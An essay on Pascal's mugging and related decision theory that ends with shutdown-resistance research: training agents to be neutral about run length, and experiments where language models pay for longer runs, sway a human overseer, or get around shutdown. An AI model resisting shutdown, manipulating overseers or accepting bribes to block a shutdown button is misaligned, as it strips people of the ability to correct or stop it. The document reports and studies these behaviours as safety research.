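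His second result is that dominance is harder to achieve when an option's advantage depends on a small chance of an extreme payoff. With an exponential background, the coin toss dominates once the average distance from zero is more than about 35 units. For the stranger's promise of 8 million to make B dominate A, that average would have to be about 13 million. A larger promise can lower the required average, but if the average is below 6 million, no promise with a credence of one in a million can make B dominate A.

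An agent with less background uncertainty than that may accept or refuse the stranger's promise, and Tarsney thinks we should treat extreme long shots as optional in this way. His rule therefore separates ordinary gambles from the stranger's without anyone choosing a cutoff, though the dividing line depends on how uncertain the agent is. An agent that cares only about its own task, and knows how that task is going, might have too little background uncertainty for the rule to recommend even the coin toss.

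The rule does not require the agent to refuse the stranger, because neither option dominates the other. If the designer then settles the choice by expected utility, and utility has no upper limit, a large enough promise will make the agent choose B again.

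## Can an agent disbelieve or refuse the offer and still maximise expected utility?

An agent could keep unlimited utilities and the expected-utility rule and still turn the stranger down. It could believe him less the more he promises, or decide in advance how to answer offers like his.

### Believing larger promises less

Suppose the agent's credence that it will receive a promised reward of r is at most c/r, for some fixed number c. The promise then adds at most (c/r) × r = c to the expected utility of B, however large r is. If c is 5, B is worth at most 9 and the agent chooses A, which is worth 10. The agent's credence is then at most one in 1.6 million for a promise of 8 million and one in 1.6 billion for a promise of 8 billion.

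If B were worth 6 by itself, the gap would be only 4, so a promise could raise B to 11 and reverse the choice. This prior (the credences an agent starts with, before any evidence) prevents large sacrifices for unlikely promises but still allows small sacrifices, as a limit on utility would. However, it does not reduce what any outcome is worth, so the agent can still pursue a huge reward once it has good evidence for it.

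In *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, the writer Gwern argues that the agent's credence should fall in exact proportion as the promised reward grows. If it falls more slowly, as we have seen, the mugger can still persuade the agent by promising more. If it falls faster, the mugger can split an offer that the agent would reject into a billion small ones that it will accept.

However, lowering the credence in proportion to the size of the promise does not stop the stranger from splitting the offer. If he can get the agent from A to B in two steps that each cost 3 units, he can attach a separate promise to each step. Each promise can add 5 units, so the agent takes both steps. To prevent this, c must also shrink with the price. For example, the agent could give a credence of at most 0.9/k to a promise to return k times what it hands over. It would then never expect to get back more than 90% of the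 price.

Gwern adds that an agent whose constant is too high will learn from broken promises. If it starts at 4 instead of 0.9 and halves the constant each time a promise is broken, it will pay twice and be indifferent the third time. Its losses are finite, but it could still lose everything if the mugger asks for that the first time.

These arguments show why an agent might want such a prior, but not why strangers' honesty should follow it. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, compares the mugging to a game in which two players each name a number and the higher number wins. Few people would agree to go first, but Pascal does so by stating his credence before he hears the reward. Baumann also notes that the mugger did not object when Pascal lowered his credence for a larger sum. If larger promises of money are less credible, larger promises of happy days may be too.

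This is difficult if the agent gives any credence to the hypothesis that the stranger can and will deliver any finite reward he names. If that credence is one in a trillion, the agent's credence in every promise starts at one in a trillion or more. To get below c/r for every r, the agent must either rule the hypothesis out completely or treat the size of the promise as evidence against it. Treating size as evidence is reasonable to some extent, because a liar can name a larger number as easily as a smaller one.

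In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, Pascal tries a formula that gives the mugger's promise of x days of bliss a probability of less than one in x million. The mugger then introduces his boss, who says that 2^x other people are silently promising the same x days. Including them makes Pascal's expected gain grow without limit as x grows, even after he divides it by 1,000 quadrillion because the story is so implausible. He switches to a formula in which the probability falls exponentially with x. The mugger complains that this is ad hoc, and Pascal admits that he has no idea what the formula should be, except that he wants it to let him keep his wallet.

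### Hanson's leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a reason that does not depend on wanting to refuse. Very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of very many others. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky calls the resulting reduction in credence a leverage penalty and works it out roughly as follows:

1. At most ten people can be solely responsible for any one event, if "solely" means that the event depends on no more than ten people's decisions.
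2. At most ten such events can settle the fate of any one person.
3. So an agent picked at random has at most a 100/X chance of being solely responsible for the fate of X people.

If someone promises to save X lives, the agent should therefore start with a credence of at most 100/X that paying would save them, so the promise is worth at most 100 lives in expectation. This is the c/r rule with c equal to 100 lives.

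The argument relies on counting people, but Bostrom's mugger offers all the happy days to Pascal himself. Yudkowsky says we can restate the argument in terms of points in a network of causes instead of people. That might cover the many separate days of one long life, but it does not obviously cover a single experience of enormous value.

Gwern objects that the penalty would make us far too pessimistic about ordinary large problems. Trillions of people may live after us, so we would have to start out thinking that humanity has perhaps a one-in-a-trillion chance of doing anything about global warming.

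Yudkowsky replies to this kind of worry that a low starting credence can rise quickly. He supposes that the hundred billion humans who have ever lived are responsible for a future containing 10^80 centuries of life. The penalty gives this a prior probability of about 10^−68. To overcome it, we need about 226 bits of evidence, which means evidence 10^68 times more likely if we are in that position than if we are not. Our eyes send the brain about a million bits a second. If we take what we see at face value, looking around the room can convince us that we live on Earth.

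### Evidence that comes too late

The penalty causes trouble when the numbers are much larger. In Yudkowsky's story, a mugger offers to save a googolplex of lives (1 followed by 10^100 zeros) for five dollars. His victim gives this a probability of about one in a googolplex and refuses. The mugger then tears open the sky. The victim still refuses, because he would need about 10^100 bits of evidence, more than any human could take in. His neurons are far more likely to have rearranged themselves by chance than the mugger is to be telling the truth.

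The same man later rejects a colleague's theory of dark energy. Her equations are simple and fit all the observations, but they imply that our descendants could create a googolplex of people, and he cannot believe that humanity could affect whether so many people exist. Yudkowsky calls him Pascal's Muggle, after the people without magic in the Harry Potter books.

He later noticed that Bayes's rule partly corrects the man's behaviour by making him respond to the strength of the evidence, though not to the size of the promise. Suppose the torn sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is honest than if he is lying. The man's credence that the mugger is honest rises from one in a googolplex to a billion in a googolplex, so the offer is now worth a billion lives in expectation. The man should pay, even though he remains almost certain that the mugger is lying.

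How easily it fails depends on c. If c is 5, evidence twice as likely to come from an honest stranger as from a dishonest one raises the maximum a promise can add from 5 to about 10, and B from 9 to 14. If c is a billionth, the stranger needs evidence stronger than 6 billion to one.

The victim's refusal to believe is harder to fix. Suppose we want the agent to reach even odds on a promise of any size when the evidence favours it by a billion to one. By Bayes's rule, the agent must start with a credence of about one in a billion in every promise. A promise of more than about 6 billion will then make it choose B without any evidence. An agent with unbounded utilities must either be open to this exploit or be unable to believe some promises, whatever evidence it receives.

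Yudkowsky would refuse the mugger's offer by reasoning inconsistently. Nobody has the computing power to work out everything their beliefs imply. If he saw strong evidence for something he had thought impossibly unlikely, he would conclude that his original estimate was wrong rather than simply update it. The mugger replies that if such evidence would convince him, he should already give the offer a higher credence. Yudkowsky answers that the mugger has to show him the evidence, not just ask him to imagine it. He admits that this is incoherent by Bayesian standards. People may well reason like this, but a designer would need to specify when an agent should abandon its prior. Yudkowsky concedes that his proposal leaves this vague.

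### Why simplicity is not enough

An agent that uses Solomonoff induction already gives complicated hypotheses lower credence, which can be enough to offset a moderately large promise. If the full story of the mugger's powers takes more than 332 bits to specify, its probability is below about 10^−100, which offsets a promise to save 10^100 lives. To offset a promise to save a googolplex lives, the story would need more than 10^100 bits, and it is far simpler than that.

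De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that the problem is general. His agent considers every environment that a computer program could describe. It gives each one a positive probability, no lower than some limit that a program could calculate, such as 2^−n for the nth program on a list. Its utility function is also computable and has no bound. The proof has four steps:

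1. Let L(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs produces, leaving out those that never finish.
2. L eventually outgrows every computable function, in the sense that it exceeds the function infinitely often. If some program could calculate a ceiling for L, we could write another that calculates the ceiling and outputs a larger number, although it is itself on the list.
3. For each program, there is an environment in which the agent's act leads to a utility at least as large in size as the program's output. The agent gives this environment a probability above some computable limit.
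4. One divided by that limit is also computable, so L exceeds it infinitely often. For infinitely many environments, the utility multiplied by the probability is therefore at least 1 in size.

A sum with infinitely many such terms cannot converge. De Blanc concludes that a computable utility function has finite expected utilities under these priors if and only if it is bounded.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc 2009) extends the result to an agent that follows a policy through a series of acts and observations. If the agent's utilities have no upper limit, every policy's expected utility is either infinite or undefined. If they also have no lower limit, the expected utility is always undefined.

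Two options with infinite expected utility tie, even if one is plainly better. An undefined expected utility is a worse problem, because it cannot be compared with anything. For example, the sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + … has no value, because its running total alternates between 1 and 0 for ever. An agent that compares options A and B by such sums cannot rank A above B, B above A or the two as equal, so its preferences are incomplete.

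An agent with de Blanc's prior has no ranking of A and B for a stranger to reverse, even before the stranger speaks. We gave A a utility of 10 by assuming that the agent was sure what A would lead to. With this prior, the agent is never sure, because some programs describe worlds in which choosing A has vast consequences. Comparing only the differences between A and B does not help, because other programs describe worlds in which only one of them has those consequences.

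The theorem doesn't apply to an agent with a leverage penalty, because the penalty lets credences fall as fast as utilities grow, which violates the theorem's condition on the prior. Yudkowsky thinks an agent also needs a complexity penalty. If the agent gave every number N a 1/N chance of being the number of lives it could save, each possibility would contribute one expected life and the total would be infinite.

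De Blanc lists other ways to avoid the problem, such as having the agent consider fewer environments or giving it utilities that no program can calculate. His 2009 result also assumes that the agent cares only about what it perceives, which he compares to caring about your perception of your family instead of your family. He thinks a bounded utility function may be the simplest remedy.

### Rewards for saying no

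Hiller and Hasan defend Pascal by pairing each unlikely reward for paying with an equally large and equally likely reward for refusing. For example, the mugger's friend might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss because he refused. Hiller and Hasan say the mugger tricks Pascal by drawing attention only to the possibilities that favour paying.

The defence does not justify ignoring every small risk. A car trip could make the climate slightly worse or slightly better, but worse is more likely, so the possibilities do not cancel. Similarly, if Pascal fears that the mugger will knock him out, stepping away lowers the risk at every moment, and standing still offers no comparable protection.

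The pairing has to match two credences more closely as the promised reward, r, grows. The agent switches from A to B when (p − q) × r is greater than 6, where p is its credence that it will get the reward if it chooses B, and q is its credence that it will get the reward if it chooses A. Suppose p is one in a million. If the promised reward is 8 million, the agent still chooses A as long as q is at least a quarter of p. If the promised reward is 8 trillion, q must be within one part in a million of p.

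Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect the prior probabilities to balance perfectly. Even if they did, the mugger's claim that he would save lives rather than take them would tip the balance slightly. Hiller and Hasan doubt that his words count in his favour. Someone with unlimited powers would have little reason to ask for Pascal's wallet, so asking for it is evidence that the mugger has no such powers. For example, if people with these powers are a thousand times less likely to ask than people without them, a credence of one in a million that he has them falls to about one in a billion.

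This may make refusing the better choice, but it does not make the possibilities cancel out. If q stays at one in a million while p falls to one in a billion, a reward of 8 trillion makes the expected value of refusing about 8 million units higher than that of paying. A slightly different estimate would favour paying just as strongly. Hiller and Hasan think Pascal has no grounds for giving either side a greater total, but accept that if he did, perhaps he should pay.

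### Magic and snow

Kaczmarek wanted a rule that would let him refuse the man who promises magic but not the warlord who promises medicine if it snows. He first considered letting agents ignore possible worlds that differ too much from their best model of the actual one. An agent could see a coin land heads ten times in a row without changing the model, but would have to replace the model if invisible goblins turned out to cause gravity.

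This fails when the agent is unsure which model is right. Suppose somebody builds a device that will destroy the world if one theory of quantum gravity is true and do nothing if its rival is true. Someone who accepts either theory would find the other outlandish, but someone who thinks they are equally likely should not turn the device on. Kaczmarek therefore counts an event as outlandish only if it happens in none of the models to which the agent gives significant credence. By this test, the magic is outlandish and snow in Los Angeles is not.

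On this view, the agent may ignore the magic even though it gives the magic some credence, so it no longer maximises expected utility over everything it considers possible. The rule resembles Martin Smith's permission to ignore abnormal risks, although Kaczmarek expects that Smith would also let him ignore the snow. A mugger can still begin with an ordinary lie, but one person can realistically deliver only so much, and to promise more he must eventually claim something fantastic.

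### What a free promise tells the agent

A promise is easy to make, so how much it should raise the agent's credence that the stranger will pay depends on how many liars would make it too. Suppose one stranger in a million would promise to pay and then do so. If all the others would make the same promise, hearing it leaves the agent's credence at one in a million. If only one in a thousand of the others would, the agent's credence rises to about one in a thousand. If the agent is known to hand over money in response to such promises, more liars have a reason to make them, which makes each promise less credible.

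*Pascal's Muggle Pays* (2017), a reply to Yudkowsky, uses this to explain why its author would refuse the mugger at first but pay once the sky opens. Muggers carry guns rather than bananas because people hand over money to muggers with guns. Similarly, if people paid everyone who claimed to have magic powers, more people would claim to have them. But opening the sky costs far more than five dollars, so a liar would gain nothing by it.

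We can compare the two policies in a small game. Suppose that once in a thousand years on average, whatever the agent's reputation, a stranger turns up who really will pay it 8 million units for choosing B. Liars come more often if they expect the agent to accept, and the agent loses 6 units each time it believes one.

| | Known to refuse | Known to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Liars each year | 100 | 10,000 |
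| Chance that a given promise is honest | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| Expected rewards each year | 0 | 8,000 |
| Cost of choosing B each year | 0 | 60,000 |
| Result, compared with always choosing A | 0 | −52,000 |

Refusing is the better policy. But when a stranger approaches an agent known to refuse, his promise has a one-in-100,000 chance of being honest and an expected value of 80 units. The agent would give up only 6 units, so accepting just once looks like a gain of 74. If strangers can foresee this reasoning, the agent will soon be known for accepting offers.

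The agent could instead keep track of the liars and accept only while a promise is worth more than 6 units. If liars keep coming as long as they profit, their number will rise to about 1,333 a year, and the agent's expected gain from accepting will fall to zero. The agent then expects to do as well as one that always refuses, but in almost every year it loses about 8,000 units.

### Refusing on the spot

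Whether an agent can keep to the better policy of refusing depends on its decision theory. Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they would cause. Refusing now cannot reduce the number of liars who have already set out, though it may discourage later ones if they hear of it. If the choice is secret or this is the last offer, an agent that follows causal decision theory will accept. To refuse, the agent would have to bind itself beforehand, for example by programming itself to reject such promises.

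An agent using functional decision theory considers which answer its decision procedure should give, counting the effects on everyone who predicts that answer. It therefore counts the liars whom a disposition to pay would attract, perhaps including the one in front of it, and can refuse on the spot without an earlier commitment. An agent that makes resolute choices can also refuse, provided it adopted a plan to do so before the stranger arrived.

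Whether an agent refuses a threat can depend on its decision theory. Suppose strangers threaten only agents that they expect to give in. An agent known to refuse keeps A, worth 10, while one known to give in gets B, worth 4. Now suppose somebody has already threatened a harm of 8 million if the agent chooses A, and the agent thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that the threat is real. The expected harm is 8, so refusing is worth 10 − 8 = 2 and giving in is worth 4. A causal decision theorist gives in unless it has already committed itself to refusing. An evidential decision theorist, which judges an act by what it is evidence of, also gives in, because refusing isn't evidence that the threat was never made. An agent that follows functional decision theory can refuse.

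Refusing works only on strangers who respond to what they expect the agent to do. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* grants that agents that refuse threats will receive fewer, but its author knows of no good way to deal with muggers who simply want to mug.

A larger reward can also overturn the policy. In the game, paying everyone becomes the better policy once the honest stranger's reward exceeds 60 million units. One commenter on *Pascal's Muggle Pays* objected that, without a leverage penalty, a tiny chance of a vast reward outweighs every worry about attracting liars. Its author replied partly that, before he meets a mugger, he does not regard unproven claims as a large source of possible gains. That is itself a very low prior for large rewards, so the strategic argument still needs one of the other defences if utility has no limit.

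Refusing also means losing honest offers, and in the game the agent gives up 8,000 expected units a year this way. Another commenter suggested a compromise in which the agent pays unless the mugger asks for too much or too many muggers have already come. The agent could also demand something in advance. If the stranger hands over 7 units before the agent chooses B, that more than makes up for losing A, even if the stranger is lying. But the agent would then turn away an honest stranger who had nothing to hand over yet, and would get 10 units instead of 8,000,004.

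## How do trained AI systems respond when rewards are attached to their options?

Razdan's warning concerns AI systems that strictly maximise expected utility. Researchers working on a different problem, how to prevent AI systems from resisting shutdown, have trained small systems so that rewards do not determine how long they choose to keep running before being shut down. But like B with a promise attached, a longer run attracts an agent because it offers more of what the agent wants.

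### Preferential gaps

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) starts from a problem with complete preferences. If an agent with complete preferences is exactly indifferent between a short run and a long one, then adding anything good to the long run, however small, will make the agent prefer it, and the agent may resist shutdown to get it. The reversal condition also applies here. Because the two runs have equal utility, any reward is enough at any positive credence.

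Thornley therefore wants agents to have preferential gaps, where a lack of preference between two options persists when one is slightly improved. In his example, someone prefers mint ice cream with chocolate chips to plain mint, but has no preference between pistachio and either kind of mint. No utility function can represent these preferences, because pistachio would need the same utility as both kinds of mint.

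He defines preferences by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X over Y, and it lacks a preference if it would sometimes choose one and sometimes the other. So an agent with a preferential gap between A and B may well choose B even without a reward. The gap only prevents a reward from making the agent always choose B.

Thornley proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, up to the moment it shuts down. A paperclip maximiser trained this way prefers a one-day run that makes 100 paperclips to a one-day run that makes 50. But it has no preference between a one-day run that makes 50 and a two-day run that makes any number. The ice-cream eater would form a preference if the mint became bad enough, but making either of these runs better or worse would not give the maximiser a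 preference between them.

Attaching a stranger's promise to the two-day run does not create a preference either. It turns the run into a gamble between two-day runs. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) assume that an agent prefers one gamble to another only if it prefers some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. The agent has no such preference here, so the promise has no effect, even if the agent's utility for paperclips has no limit.

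### When the agent cannot be sure how long it will run

An agent rarely knows how long it will run, since almost anything it does leaves some chance of shutdown at any time. Thornley argues that an agent that satisfies POST and some further conditions will then follow a rule he calls Neutrality+. As Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) state the rule in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the agent calculates an act's expected utility separately for each possible length of run, then adds the results without weighting them by how likely each length is.

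One argument for this rule is that an agent satisfying POST leaves the length of its run to chance even when it could choose the length for free. Thornley and colleagues say that if the agent then paid to change the odds, it would be like someone who decides to toss a coin and then pays to bias it.

In the table's invented example, the agent loses 1 unit if it blocks its shutdown button. In the last row, a stranger promises the agent 8 million units for blocking it, and the agent gives the promise its usual one-in-a-million chance of being kept.

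| | Utility if the run is short | Utility if the run is long | Chance of a long run | Expected utility | Sum under Neutrality+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 10 | 20 | 10% | 11 | 30 |
| Block the button | 9 | 19 | 90% | 18 | 28 |
| Block the button, with the promise | 17 | 27 | 90% | 26 | 44 |

Without the promise, an expected-utility maximiser blocks the button because a long run is worth more and blocking makes one likely. An agent that follows Neutrality+ leaves the button alone because blocking gives it 1 unit less whether the run is long or short. The promise adds 8 units for blocking at either length, so both agents block the button.

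An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ therefore won't give anything up for a longer run, but a stranger could still pay it to block the shutdown button. Thornley and colleagues' argument that such agents will not resist shutdown assumes that, compared with resisting, allowing shutdown is at least as good for the agent at every possible length of run and better at some length. A large enough bribe to resist makes that assumption false.

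The stranger's promise can also reverse the original choice between A and B. If neither option affects when the agent shuts down, A is worth 10 and B is worth 4 at both lengths, so their sums are 20 and 8. The promise raises B to 12 at both lengths and its sum to 24. Thornley notes that agents of this kind have complete preferences once deployed. No reward can close the gaps between options that cannot all lead to the same lengths of run, but real choices seldom involve such options. To resist the stranger in ordinary choices, the agent would still need a limit on its utilities or one of the other defences.

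### How the training works

Thornley and colleagues developed a training method called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. The agent moves around a small grid that contains coins of different values and a button that postpones shutdown. Training makes the agent more likely to repeat whatever has earned it a high reward. DReST calculates the reward as follows:

1. The agent plays the same grid many times in a row. Each round is short, or long if the agent presses the button.
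2. The trainers divide the value of the coins it collects by the most it could have collected in a round of that length. Collecting everything available earns 1 in a short round and also 1 in a long round.
3. They multiply the result by 0.9 to the power of N − (i − 1)/k. Here i is the number of the round, N is how many earlier rounds had the same length, and k is how many lengths are available.
4. The agent cannot remember earlier rounds or tell one round from another, so it cannot simply alternate between short and long.

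The term (i − 1)/k is the number of earlier rounds that would have had this length if the agent had chosen every length equally often. Suppose the agent has played three long rounds and one short one. In the fifth round, the trainers multiply the reward for a long round by 0.9^(3−2) = 0.9 and the reward for a short round by 0.9^(1−2), or about 1.11. If the agent chose a long round 64 times in a row, the last would earn less than 4% of the full reward.

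The agent cannot keep count, so it does best by choosing the length at random. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximizes expected reward chooses each length equally often and collects as much as possible within each.

### Coins and buttons

In their main experiment, a round lasted four moves, or eight if the agent pressed the button. The best coin within reach was worth 2 in a short round and 3 in a long one. They trained ten agents with DReST and ten with an ordinary reward equal to the value of the coins. Each agent trained for 131,072 rounds.

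Each agent received two scores, neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is 1 if the agent chooses the two lengths equally often and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose.

| | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| DReST | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The agents trained with the ordinary reward nearly always pressed the button and took the coin worth 3. Those trained with DReST pressed it about half the time, taking the coin worth 3 when they pressed it and the coin worth 2 when they didn't.

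Thornley and colleagues combine results from two other grids to argue that DReST produces preferential gaps. In one, the agents chose at random between a short round with a coin worth 1 and a long round with a coin worth 2, but in long rounds they always took the coin worth 2 over another worth 1. In the other, both lengths offered a coin worth 1, and the agents again chose between the lengths at random. So doubling the coin's value in the long round did not make the agents prefer the long round.

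This is weaker evidence than it seems. Each grid had its own separately trained agents, so no single agent displayed the whole pattern. Step 2 of the training also removed the better coin's advantage, since the coin worth 2 earned 2/2 in one grid and the coin worth 1 earned 1/1 in the other, a reward of 1 in both cases. Because the agents were never offered a higher reward for a long round, they never turned one down.

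Another experiment comes closer to testing an offer. Thornley and colleagues left out the division in step 2, so a more valuable coin earned a higher reward. The coin for one length was worth 1, and the value of the other ranged from 0.01 to 100. They trained ten agents with DReST for each value. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. An agent that chooses one length 89% of the time scores 0.5, so that score is not very neutral. Thornley and colleagues say that a number below 0.9 in step 3 would widen the range.

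Of the four kinds of stability, this experiment bears most on choice stability, because it tests whether a larger reward makes an agent settle on one option. But the agent always received the coin it reached, so the coin was more like the shopkeeper's wage than the stranger's promise. Each agent also had the same coins throughout its training, and none was offered anything new afterward.

To test whether the training carries over to new grids, Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 grids with two standard learning algorithms, then ran them on 200 others. The DReST agents scored about 0.75 for neutrality with one algorithm and 0.77 with the other. On the new grids they were also 11% and 18% more useful than agents trained with the ordinary reward, although the ordinary agents did better on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST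 agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

### Language models that can pay to delay shutdown

A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* applies DReST to two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training them on 2,048 written tasks. Each task offered four options: a good short run, a bad short run, a good long run and a bad long run. The researchers then tested the models on 500 new tasks of the same form, about subjects that had not come up in training.

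They also gave the models 500 tasks of a kind the models had not trained on, in which the length of the run was uncertain. The model could leave the chances of shutdown as they were or make a longer run more likely. The second option always raised the model's expected score but lowered its score for each length of run, just as blocking the button does in the table above. A model that maximised its expected score would always choose the second option, while one that followed Neutrality+ never would. The researchers read off the probability that the model gave to each option instead of sampling answers.

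| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing a long run, when lengths are certain | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Average probability of paying for a longer run | 62.0% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 22.7% |
| Share of tasks in which paying is the likeliest choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0.0% |

The training roughly halved the probability of paying, although the researchers had never trained the models on tasks of this kind. Increased randomness alone would not explain this, because it would have moved both averages towards 50%, whereas Qwen's fell well below 50% and Llama's moved further away from it. In an earlier experiment, the smaller Llama-3.2-3B could get a longer run by influencing a human overseer, and training reduced how often it did so from 91% to 47%.

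The figures from before training also bear on Razdan's premise. Neither model strictly maximised its expected score, since each gave a large probability to the option with the lower expected score. Factors other than the score may have influenced their choices, but a stranger who calculated his promise on the assumption that only the score mattered could not have relied on the result.

The researchers also ran a control that resembles a bribe. In 200 tasks, making a longer run more likely raised the model's score at every run length, as well as its expected score. The trained Qwen favoured doing this, as the last row of the button example would lead us to expect. When doing it left the score at each length unchanged, Qwen was close to indifferent. The trained Llama was reluctant even when its score rose at every length. The researchers count this as a mistake, because Llama was turning down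 a better option that no stranger had invented, though the same reluctance might make it harder to bribe.

Like the coin experiment, these tasks test something close to choice stability. They show how a model's choices respond to the scores described in a prompt, but not whether its utilities stay the same over time or whether it would protect them from change. None of these experiments includes results for a huge reward at a tiny probability, so they don't show whether the stranger's promise would work on Qwen or Llama, with or without the training.

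A change of wording can alter such choices even when the rewards stay the same, so it is also hard to tell how far they reflect lasting preferences. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 larger models a list of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. When the prompt told them to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and to zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that explaining how to shut down removed the resistance completely in the three models they tested.

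### The price of neutrality

An agent that ignores the rewards of a longer run won't favor running longer, even when it has good reason to. Thorstad describes a grid in which pressing the button gives the agent three more moves, enough to collect two coins. An agent with maximum neutrality still presses it only half the time, and would do the same for a thousand coins. He concludes that the loss in performance has no upper limit.

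He compares the agent's reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes, which is that you would be better off having kept the money whether or not you end up in jail. The argument leaves out that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, the agent does as well as it can for each length of run but ignores its influence on the length.

Cullen and colleagues accept that the total number of coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness. They chose a different measure because an agent that scored well on the total would have to prefer longer runs, and might then resist shutdown. Thornley argues that agents that follow Neutrality+ can still be useful in the ordinary sense, and the researchers plan to test this. Thorstad's point still applies within the grids, though, because if no reward can make an agent prefer a longer run, an honest reward cannot either.

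### Would the gaps survive a series of trades?

Incomplete preferences can expose an agent to money pumps. Suppose an agent with the ice-cream preferences has mint with chocolate chips. It has no preference between pistachio and either kind of mint, so it might swap its ice cream for pistachio and then swap the pistachio for plain mint. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it ends up with something it likes less than what it started with.

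Thornley replies that the agent can make a plan and keep to it. One way is to follow the Caprice Rule, under which the agent rules out any series of trades whose result it likes less than another available result, then chooses any of the remaining series and sticks to it. In the example, it can keep the mint with chocolate chips or stop at pistachio, but it will not end up with plain mint.

The Caprice Rule also helps when a series of trades leads to something better. Suppose the agent has plain mint and can trade it for pistachio, then trade that for mint with chocolate chips. An agent that trades only for things it prefers will refuse the pistachio and never reach the chocolate chips. An agent that follows the Caprice Rule will accept at least the first trade. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proves that a related rule makes agents with incomplete preferences immune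 to every money pump that their own preferences would force them through, even when they are uncertain about the future.

Gustafsson considers it irrational for an agent's preference between two options to depend on what happened earlier. Thornley answers that a designer needs only an agent that can keep to a plan, whether or not philosophers would call it rational. Keeping to a plan also requires less of this agent than of one with circular preferences, which must at some point choose an option it likes less. This agent's plan only settles choices between options that the agent does not rank.

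Critics object that such agents would gradually develop complete preferences. Agents often don't know which trades are coming, but if the odds are roughly known, a designer or training process may do better by giving the agent a preference where it lacks one. Suppose an agent with no preference between mint and pistachio must choose one. There is a 60% chance that it will then be able to trade only pistachio, for mint with chocolate chips, and a 40% chance that it will be able to trade only mint, for an improved pistachio. An agent that chooses at random misses the improvement half the time. One that always takes pistachio misses it only 40% of the time, so a designer has a reason to make the agent prefer pistachio.

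That reason disappears if the two chances are equal, because every way of choosing then misses an improvement half the time. It also disappears if the agent can foresee the trades and plan for them. But training may well expose an agent to some trades more often than others, and the agent may not foresee them.

Another worry is that once an agent has settled on a plan, it will act as if its preferences were complete. It might randomly choose a plan in which nobody presses the shutdown button, then stop anyone from pressing it. Defenders reply that the agent will not give up anything to make a long run more likely than a short one, either before or after somebody improves the long run. An agent with complete preferences cannot refuse in both cases. This reply relies on the agent having to give something up to resist, so it fails if a stranger pays the agent to resist.

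The usual argument for goal preservation also gives the agent little reason to keep the gaps in its preferences, because filling a gap doesn't necessarily lead to choices that are bad by its current standards. If an agent with no preference between mint and pistachio came to prefer pistachio, it would choose pistachio, which it doesn't currently consider worse than choosing mint. A stranger might be able to get the agent to accept the change for a very small payment.

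The agent would have a reason to refuse the offer if the new preference led it to make choices elsewhere that it now considers worse. Designers could also try to train it to value its current preferences, including the gaps. The experiments with coins and language models did not test whether a trained agent would keep its gaps if someone offered it a reward for closing them.
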